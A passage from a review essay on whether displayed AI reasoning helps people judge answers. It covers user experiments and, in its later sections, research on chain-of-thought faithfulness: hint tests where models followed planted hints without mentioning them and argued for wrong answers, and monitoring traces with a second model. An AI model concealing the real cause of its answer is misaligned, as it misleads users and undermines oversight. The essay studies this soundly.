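Someone who copied every answer would have scored 5, and the full-trace group's score was closest to that. In written comments, 35% of this group described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Another 21% said they worked out their own answer and checked it against the AI's, compared with 29% of the summary group. About 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one of them called the responses "so incredibly long".

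No group judged its own work well. On average, participants in all three groups were a little over 80% confident but right about 60% of the time, and their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by always reporting 50% confidence. People who said they planned and checked their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how interesting and exciting they found the chatbot. Both kinds of reasoning raised these ratings, and people who gave higher ratings overestimated their scores by more. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, trust no longer predicted overestimation. This fits the idea that people mistake a pleasant experience for a successful one. But the researchers didn't vary enjoyment directly, and enjoyment and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.65), so it's hard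 to separate their effects.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recorded how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants had finished secondary school, so they would know many of the terms but would rarely be able to solve the problems. This makes their position close to that of Goldman's novice.

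Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its raw reasoning trace. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and people earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so their traces contained whatever signs of error such mistakes leave.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone
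- the answer with R1's raw trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which a second model wrote in under 250 words
- the answer with an argument for it, which a third model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, which the same third model wrote

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) follow from them.

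| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, and their d′ was the highest of the five groups. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance of answers whether or not the answers are right. This conclusion partly fits the results for one-sided arguments but doesn't fit those for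 traces.

The threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the average wrong answer, was about −0.10 with or without a trace. Acceptance bias (c) became more negative with traces, but this need not mean that the traces were persuasive. Because c is measured from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, it also falls if right answers seem more plausible and the threshold stays the same.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the tables, that share fell from 47.3% with answers alone to 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments. The paper also describes the two-sided arguments as the only display that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance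 of wrong ones, but the summaries did both too, by smaller amounts.

### How far chance could explain the difference

These groups were small, each making about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgements were independent, each d′ in the table would have a standard error of about 0.18. The difference in d′ between traces and answers alone is 0.41, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.92. If traces had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time.

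| Effect of adding the trace | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | +14.6 points | +2 to +28 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | −0.2 points | −14 to +14 |
| d′ | +0.41 | −0.09 to +0.92 |

So the experiment doesn't establish that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can't rule out that traces make people accept noticeably more wrong answers. Each person made eight judgements, so the judgements weren't fully independent. Four of them were about the same four problems for everyone, and the result might not carry over to other problems.

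The paper doesn't directly test traces against answers alone, because its regressions compare every display with the two-sided arguments. Dividing one published odds ratio by another gives a rough comparison that allows for differences between people and problems. By this estimate, the odds of accepting a right answer were about 2.2 times as high with a trace as without one, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about the same.

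All four displays had a higher d′ than answers alone, but the four comparisons share one small control group. If those people happened to be unusually bad at the task, every display would look informative. Pooling all four display groups doesn't help much, since the difference would still arise by chance about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.41 between two groups, an experiment would need roughly 77 people in each, about three times as many as Palod and colleagues had.

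### Traces that people found unhelpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called the one-sided arguments helpful most often (83%), although another model had written them after R1 answered. They called the raw traces helpful least often (56.5%).

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how people judged answers when they found the trace helpful and when they didn't.

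| Trace seemed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the trace left them dissatisfied. This fits Nguyen's argument about clarity, since readers stop looking once they are satisfied but carry on while they are confused. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided that the answer was wrong may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

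If dissatisfaction does help, tidying up a trace could remove something useful. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and its trace includes repeated doubts about a rule it has used, each followed by a check that confirms the rule. The summary of this trace only states the rule, applies it and gives the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the trace contained any doubts. The d′ was 0.19 lower for summaries than for raw traces, which is consistent with losing something useful, but a difference of that size between such small groups is weak evidence.

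The traces also seemed to help people who couldn't have solved the problem themselves. When people said they had no idea how to solve it, their judgements were 46.7% accurate with the answer alone and 58.9% accurate with a trace. When they thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.7%. When they said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% without a trace and 63.6% with one, but few judgements were in this category. If the first two gains are real, they suggest that novices can sometimes get a rough sense of whether reasoning is going well even when they can't check the steps.

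### Arguments for and against an answer

Compared with answers alone, two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7.3, so people accepted the same share of answers overall, but more of those they accepted were right. They told right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people shown traces did (d′ of 0.54 and 0.57), but were less ready to accept answers.

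Which display is better therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm a mistake does. People accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers with traces than with two-sided arguments. By the earlier break-even formula, if the AI is right half the time, traces are better only when accepting a wrong answer does no more harm than accepting a right one does good. If the AI is right 95% of the time, traces are better unless the harm is more than about 19 times the benefit.

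The evidence for two-sided arguments is no stronger than the evidence for traces. In the paper's regression, people judged answers significantly more accurately with two-sided arguments than with answers alone (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the improvement was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Both significant results come from a set of 15 comparisons, in which one or two would often reach significance by chance.

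It is also unclear why two-sided arguments would help. For the integral that R1 solved correctly, the case against the answer lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting to divide by two, none of which R1 made. Warnings like these could accompany almost any answer, so they might make people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the answer is wrong, though, the model that writes the arguments may sometimes point out the actual mistake to the reader. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give some people generic objections and others objections that identify a real error.

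### Smaller experiments

Some smaller studies are more favourable to displayed reasoning. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) gave 84 people an AI assistant for analysing data. Displaying the assistant's reasoning improved "representational fidelity", roughly how accurate a picture of the data people get from the system.

That is plausible for this kind of work. If an assistant reports that sales fell in March, the displayed steps may show that it left out one region, which the user can check against their question. The display improved fidelity, and fidelity was associated with better task performance, but this indirect link is weaker evidence than a direct finding that people performed better with the display.

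A related experiment suggests that users should choose when to see an explanation. In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) compared automatic explanations with explanations on request among 96 people. Explanations on request took less mental effort to process, and lower effort was associated with higher trust and better performance. Both groups could get explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether having them helped.

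The largest reported benefit comes from one of the smallest studies, *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust another party. Their accuracy was 29% higher with a language model's explanations than without them, and their confidence was 25% higher. If most of the explanations argued for the right answer, the volunteers could have made both gains just by following them. Bansal and colleagues raised the same problem about earlier experiments.

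Other studies found no effect on trust, or a general rise in reliance. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted a language model that produced plans. People trusted a conventional planning program much more, which the researchers attributed to its correct plans. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested answers to general knowledge questions with and without supporting explanations. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers.

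The tone of an AI's reasoning can matter as much as its content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each accompanied by sound or flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

| Version of the reasoning | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| Ends with a confident sentence | 96% |
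| No such sentence | 91% |
| Ends with a doubtful sentence | 84% |

One sentence of confidence or doubt changed acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by 8. A system could add the confident sentence to any answer. Noticing a real flaw can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In the paper's example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California, but the AI still correctly answers that the city is not on the American West Coast.

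Other findings describe only how people feel about the display. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether 50 people could find planted errors and asked how much they would rely on each format. For problems the model had solved correctly, participants said they would rely more on step-by-step reasoning (4.04 out of 5) than on a direct answer (3.32). *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an earlier tool that increased people's sense of control and confidence by letting them inspect and edit a model's reasoning. It also describes a mental health chatbot that seemed more empathetic when it displayed brief reflections. These findings may matter to a company choosing an interface, but they don't show whether people made better decisions.

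### Reasoning that can reveal a mistake

Chen and colleagues found clear signs that seeing the AI's reasoning led people to accept more wrong answers, while Palod and colleagues did not. These results seem to conflict, but both could be right because the AI's mistakes were different. In the hiring task, the AI lacked a score that people had, so its reasoning could be sensible and still lead to the wrong decision. In the science problems, R1 had all the information it needed but reasoned incorrectly, so its trace could contain signs of the mistake.

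The two experiments also showed people different text. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment showed a rewritten argument for the decision, while the other showed raw traces, which included the model's doubts and detours. Commercial systems rarely show raw traces, so the hiring experiment may be the better guide to everyday use, particularly when people ask for advice about their own lives and know things they haven't told the AI.

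The evidence on acceptance bias is better than the evidence on discrimination. Polished reasoning that supports an answer probably makes people somewhat readier to accept it. The hiring experiment, with hundreds of people, found this effect, though it was only a few points, and Kim and colleagues' results on explanations agree. In the logic experiment, summaries raised trust but had no measurable effect on scores.

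None of the experiments here establishes that showing people an AI's reasoning makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raw traces are the most promising display, but the evidence for them comes mainly from 25 people who judged eight answers each. A larger experiment could settle much of this by using a single model, including mistakes the model made itself, and showing some people the answer alone, others the raw trace, and others a summary of that trace. If the advantage of raw traces held up, companies that replace them with summaries would be hiding some of the evidence people need to judge the answers.

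## Whether readers can find the errors in displayed reasoning

Palod and colleagues asked people whether answers were right, so their results can't show whether anyone found the mistake in a reasoning trace. Other researchers have tested this by putting errors into reasoning and asking people to find them.

### Planting an error

A model's own mistakes are awkward to use in such a test, because one trace may contain several and experts may disagree about where they are. Researchers therefore often start with sound reasoning and add a single error of a known kind. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this with moral judgements about pictures. Each item combined an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers made the items in four steps:

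1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, generated step-by-step reasoning. Its instructions told it not to skip steps, contradict itself or add details.
2. A second model and two human annotators checked that this "clean" reasoning had none of those faults.
3. For the flawed versions, the researchers deleted a step that the verdict depended on, reversed a claim so that it contradicted an earlier one, or inserted a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.
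4. Annotators checked 120 of the altered versions. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%.

Each of 800 online workers saw one item and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Because some workers saw clean reasoning, the earlier measure of discrimination (d′) also applies here. A hit now means flagging flawed reasoning, and a false alarm means flagging clean reasoning. The values in the d′ column below are calculated from the published rates.

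| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |

People missed about three in ten contradictions, a third of invented details and six in ten omitted steps. Those who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for reasoning without errors.

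Readers are probably worse at finding errors in everyday use. Before participants saw the reasoning, the study's instructions mentioned that they would be asked about errors, but chatbot users get no such prompt.

### Why a missing step is hard to see

Suppose a car hire company requires drivers to be at least 25 and to have held a licence for a year. Sam is 27 and passed his driving test six months ago. Can he hire a car? Sound reasoning would go like this:

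1. Drivers must be at least 25 and have held a licence for a year.
2. Sam is 27, so he is old enough.
3. He passed his test six months ago, so he hasn't held a licence for a year.
4. He can't hire a car.

Three different errors could lead to the opposite answer:

- **Contradiction:** step 3 becomes "He passed his test six months ago, so he has held a licence for more than a year." A reader can see the mistake within the sentence.
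- **Invented detail:** step 3 becomes "The company waives the licence rule for drivers over 25." A reader can catch this by comparing it with the rules in the question.
- **Missing step:** step 3 disappears, and the reasoning goes straight from Sam's age to the conclusion that he can hire a car.

The last version reads smoothly, and a reader who checks its first two steps will find both true. To catch the error, the reader has to remember the second half of the rule and notice that no step applies it. If step 1 had also left out the licence rule, a reader who had never seen the company's terms could have noticed the error only by already knowing the rule. Missing steps are therefore especially hard for Goldman's novice to notice, because the novice doesn't know which steps a sound argument would need.

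People often leave out obvious steps, and readers fill them in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a deleted step too obvious to mention. If so, they were arguably right not to flag it, and the 39.4% figure understates how capable readers are.

AI models had the same difficulty. The six that Park and colleagues tested on the items caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. In one comparison of differently worded requests, a model asked a general question about errors caught 31% of missing steps. Defining the three kinds of error raised this to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Telling the model to look for missing premises raised it to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Readers might also do better if they knew what kinds of error to look for, though the researchers didn't test this with people.

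Park and colleagues argue that missing steps are also the most common error in practice. They had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six models and reported missing steps in about 56% to 68% of it. But in a follow-up that generated reasoning with the same instructions, the check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's output. The checking instructions had also flagged 20% of the reasoning that people had verified as clean, so many of the reported errors may not be real. Missing steps may well be the most common error, but these figures don't establish how often they occur.

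### Judging the reasoning by its answer

For each situation, Park and colleagues prepared one version with the verdict most annotators had given and one with the opposite verdict. The table shows how often people flagged an error in each case.

| Reasoning | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

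People caught many more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they also flagged far more of the clean reasoning. Their ability to tell flawed reasoning from clean, measured by d′, was lower with a wrong verdict for all three kinds of error. For contradictions, d′ was 1.88 with a right verdict and 1.53 with a wrong one. So a wrong verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean.

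Readers may have been justified in flagging some of the clean reasoning. If an argument reaches a moral conclusion that most people reject, a reader can reasonably suspect a flaw, even if the argument skips no step, contains no contradiction and invents nothing. If so, the figures understate how well people told flawed reasoning from clean reasoning when the verdict was wrong.

Still, people seem to have used the verdict to judge the reasoning, although reasoning is displayed to help them judge the verdict. When the reasoning had no planted errors, average trust was 4.45 for right verdicts and 1.97 for wrong ones, a bigger difference than any planted error made. Most people have views about how others should behave, so they could compare the verdict with their own opinion.

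### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged versions and "definitely" and "clear" in the confident ones.

| Wording | Flagged as containing an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't raise their trust. Park and colleagues conclude that it suppresses scrutiny. They may be right, but the percentages for reported errors seem to combine flawed and clean reasoning, since they average about 46%, while people flagged about 58% of flawed reasoning on average. Confident wording could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, by making people less ready to report errors rather than less able to find them. The researchers say the effect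 was largest for missing steps, which suggests that at least part of it came from errors people overlooked.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a closing sentence about certainty affected trust as well as acceptance. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the information averaged 4.14 after a confident sentence, 3.97 with no such sentence and 3.75 after a doubtful one.

The two experiments may have produced different results because of their designs. The added sentence was hard to miss because it explicitly described the model's certainty about its thinking. Each person also saw confident, doubtful and plain versions, and so could compare them. In the study of moral judgements, each person saw only one item and had no other wording for comparison.

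Sun and colleagues added the sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so relying on them could not help anyone judge it.

### Nearly perfect detection

The 50 students tested by Lim and colleagues did much better. The researchers planted errors in answers to school maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, then asked the students which step, if any, was wrong. They report that students shown plain step-by-step reasoning located 95.5% of errors and raised false alarms on only 7.7% of sound traces.

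These percentages come from small counts. The 95.5% is 21 out of 22, which excludes two flawed traces in which people saw no error. Including those, people located 21 of 24 errors, or 87.5% (95% interval about 69% to 96%). The false alarms were 2 out of 26. The table gives these counts for all six formats and how many people chose each as the most helpful.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Most helpful |
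|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Plans were the most popular format, but only by two votes. Together, the three formats that added a plan, smaller questions or a template got 31 of the 50 votes, while plain steps got 11. Yet people located more errors with plain steps than with any of those three, and the gap between plain steps and plans is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The differences in false alarms are much less certain. Lim and colleagues point out that the false-alarm rate was 2.7 times as high with smaller questions as with plain steps, but that compares five false alarms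 with two, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time.

People noticed an error in 92% to 96% of the flawed traces in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how well people could locate it. A plan may draw readers' attention to the overall approach when the mistake is in a single calculation.

These students did much better than the people who judged moral reasoning. Both groups were asked directly about errors, so that instruction can't explain the gap. The kinds of error partly explain it, because Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, not missing steps. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details that people caught in the moral reasoning study.

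Short, checkable problems probably helped too. The traces averaged about four steps, and most adults can redo a line of school arithmetic. But *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this isn't enough for readers to find errors reliably. In its experiment, 125 university students looked for errors in school maths solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. Those who saw plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 66.1% of the time.

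Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The plain-text group's score of 73.5% means it caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on how many students recognized the correct one. That is closer to the results for contradictions in moral reasoning than to the near-perfect detection with plain steps. Students who saw interactive versions of the same solutions did better.

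Two features of the study by Lim and colleagues may account for much of the remaining difference. Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of error, while Zhou and colleagues planted nine, including missing steps. Lim's students also saw the same problem in all six formats, only some of which had errors. After reading a sound version, a student could spot the error in a flawed one just by noticing that a number had changed. Ordinary users rarely see several versions of the same reasoning, although they could ask a chatbot the same question again.

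### Errors that leave the answer right

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, flawed reasoning lowered acceptance by only 8 points. This small drop doesn't necessarily mean that people mostly ignored the flaws. In the Miami example, the answer was right despite the flawed reasoning, so accepting it was not a mistake.

The researchers wrote a sound and a flawed version of the reasoning for each claim, apparently without changing the answer. If the other answers were also right, people should have accepted every answer in both versions, and the flaws caused them to reject about 16 more right answers out of 204. Some participants noticed the mismatch, and one described the reasoning as "inconsistent, even when the model seemed to reach the correct answer". The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often flawed reasoning would persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

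*ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of long reasoning traces, also found that errors in individual steps seldom affected the final answer. When the model had not used an error, it had switched to a different strategy in 40% of cases, corrected the error during a check in 33%, and rejected the underlying assumption in 10%.

A reader who finds an error in a long trace therefore has only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. To learn more, they have to work out whether the answer depends on the faulty step. In the hire car example, misstating Sam's age as 28 would make no difference to the answer, but saying he passed his test two years ago would matter a great deal.

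### Long traces, little time

Real traces can be far longer than the ones in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) counted 2,030 sentences in 13 traces from a public test set, or about 156 per trace. They also asked nine experienced users to look for errors in an example trace. Several found it too long and repetitive, and four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to their premises. One user of the researchers' trace-checking tool found a subtler problem in a trace about baseball statistics. The model marked a figure as uncertain early on, then repeated it as fact in later steps without finding new evidence, so someone who read only the last part would have seen no sign of doubt.

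In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students who read plain text spent about 65 seconds on each solution, or roughly 12 seconds per step. If each sentence took as long as a step, checking a 156-sentence trace would take about half an hour. This estimate is rough, because a step can contain several sentences and many sentences in a long trace make no claim that needs checking. But even if checking took only ten minutes, few people would do it for an answer they had requested in seconds.

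None of these experiments compared experts with novices or put people under time pressure as they looked for errors in reasoning. A related study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, suggests that both factors matter. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced them more when they were short of time, and more experienced participants relied on it less. Under time pressure, they didn't abandon correct estimates more often, but their mistakes were larger when they did. The AI's estimate came without any reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning traces.

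Expertise should help most with missing steps, because a specialist knows what a complete argument would include. But apparent support can still mislead specialists. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians, who gave up a correct first answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

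People who know little about a subject may not use the reasoning to look for errors. One participant told Sun and colleagues that, on unfamiliar topics, seeing the AI's thinking "helped me feel more confident".

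## Whether displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached

People can use a model's displayed reasoning as an argument for its answer or as a report of how the model reached it. An argument's quality depends only on its premises and steps, so a reader who checks them all and finds no mistake has learned that the argument is sound. This check doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way. The reasoning can serve as a report only if it is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

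*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes what researchers found when they traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. Alongside ordinary calculation, the model used something like a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1 and left out the lookup table. A reader can confirm that 6 plus 9 is 15 and that carrying the 1 gives 95, but this check would not reveal the lookup table.

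That explanation gives a valid argument for the sum but doesn't faithfully report how the model reached it. This doesn't harm someone who only wants to know the sum. The researchers asked for the explanation after the model had answered, so it doesn't show that reasoning generated before the answer would be equally unfaithful.

A faithful report of how a model reached an answer can also be a bad argument for that answer. A trace for the divisor problem might show the model reasoning that the user seems to expect 3, so the answer should be 3. This gives the user no reason to believe the answer, but it may be very useful because it reveals that the model based the answer on the user's expectation.

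Fok and Weld argued that for a single decision, being able to verify an answer matters more than knowing how the AI reached it. That works for arithmetic, but suppose a chatbot recommends one of two job applicants and cites her ten years of experience as the reason. The employer can confirm the ten years, but whether they outweigh the other applicant's degree is a matter of judgement, and the employer may be relying on the model's. If the model favoured whichever applicant came first in the prompt, its recommendation is no evidence that she is the better candidate, and checking her experience won't reveal this bias.

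Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that the account disclose every relevant influence on the answer. Under the first requirement, the trace that admits to following the user would be unfaithful, because copying a guess isn't sound reasoning. It seems better to judge soundness separately, since readers most need an accurate account of the reasoning when it is bad.

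### The hint test

Researchers usually can't read off what caused a model's answer. They can, however, plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or made-up data about the question that lists A as correct.
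3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to A. The hint was the only difference, so it presumably caused the change.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with a subtler hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the models' reasoning, which contained detailed arguments for the chosen options, including the wrong ones.

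Two later teams tested models given extra training to reason before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. James Chua and Owain Evans compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The table gives the figures that Barez and colleagues report.

| Model | Researchers | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yanda Chen and colleagues | about 25% |
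| DeepSeek-R1 | Yanda Chen and colleagues | about 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chua and Evans | 7% |

Training a model to reason seems to help a lot, but even R1 left the hint out of its reasoning in at least four cases out of ten. R1's two scores differ by 20 points, so the result depends heavily on which hints researchers use and how they score the reasoning. These models are old, and the percentages are not reliable estimates for current ones.

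Displayed reasoning sometimes contains errors that a reader can spot. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, one of which turned 0.8 into 4 on the grounds that 4/5 is 0.8. An analysis of the model's internals found that these steps had little effect on the answer. A reader who knows some mathematics could reject the change from 0.8 to 4 without knowing about the hint. An argument about symptoms or contracts may contain no such obvious error, because a fluent writer can often make a decent case for more than one answer.

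Ordinary users often include hints like the professor hint in their questions. A tenant might write, "My landlord says this clause is enforceable. Is it?" If the model adopts the landlord's view and then argues for it, the tenant may mistake the answer for an independent opinion.

### Why the real cause can go missing

Barez and colleagues think unfaithful reasoning follows partly from how language models work. A model processes information along many paths at once, but text is a single sequence. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a procedure for square roots, and match the question to similar ones in its training data. A short written explanation will probably describe only one of these.

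Another test is to delete or change a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. If a model still answers 12 after researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12", Barez and colleagues take this to show that it wasn't relying on that line. But they also explain that when one way of reaching the answer is blocked, another can take over. So the test shows that the model didn't need the line, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

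It is just as hard to prove that the written reasoning did affect the answer. Models often do better when they write out their reasoning, but some of the benefit may come from the extra computation that goes with extra text, whatever the text says. On some tasks, models also improved when researchers added meaningless filler, such as dots. Models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

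Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone does not explain how a model works. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought treated them as explanations, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They think chains of thought are good for communication and don't want people to stop using them, but they want researchers to test whether the stated steps affect the answer.

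Barez and colleagues also discuss the objection that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. That justification doesn't show how the model reached the diagnosis, but it still helps a doctor check it. Barez and colleagues reply that it could also hide a systematic bias. Both points matter to a doctor, because the textbook argument can support the current patient's diagnosis but gives little evidence about whether the model will be right about the next patient.

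Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete reports as unfaithful, even though any prose account of such a complicated computation has to leave things out. On questions that require several steps of inference, many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Allowing models to generate more text also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

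This is a good reason not to dismiss traces as fiction, but it doesn't help the tenant much. A trace could be accurate in every line and omit only the fact that the landlord's opinion decided the answer.

### When a model needs to write things down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defended traces on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper treats a trace as a scratchpad rather than a story about the model's thinking. Most people can add 2 and 2 in their heads, but if they multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, they leave their working behind. Likewise, if a model can't do a task without its scratchpad, the scratchpad should contain signs of how the model did the task.

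The hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that models could use them without writing anything down. METR's researchers therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. According to one clue, an email exchange, adding 4 to the solution of a riddle would give the target answer. In the riddle, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. To use the clue, a model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and then add 4 to get 15.

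METR also fixed a weakness in the original test. A model that is unsure about a multiple-choice question may change its answer by chance when asked again with a clue, in which case the clue had no influence that should appear in its reasoning. METR used mathematics questions with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and kept only those the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

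The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B depended on how faithfulness was defined. Under a strict definition, the model had to acknowledge the clue in its trace. Under a relaxed one, it could instead show every major step from the clue to the answer. METR gives the example of the clue "7 + 8 * 2". If a model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23, its trace fails the strict definition but meets the relaxed one.

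METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly failed to meet the relaxed definition. But under the strict definition, the models were unreliable even with complex clues.

In a further test, a second AI model read each question and trace, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where it hadn't. It did about as well on clues the first model could use without writing out its reasoning. These results are impressive, but if models used a hidden clue in only 1 answer out of 100, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about four to one.

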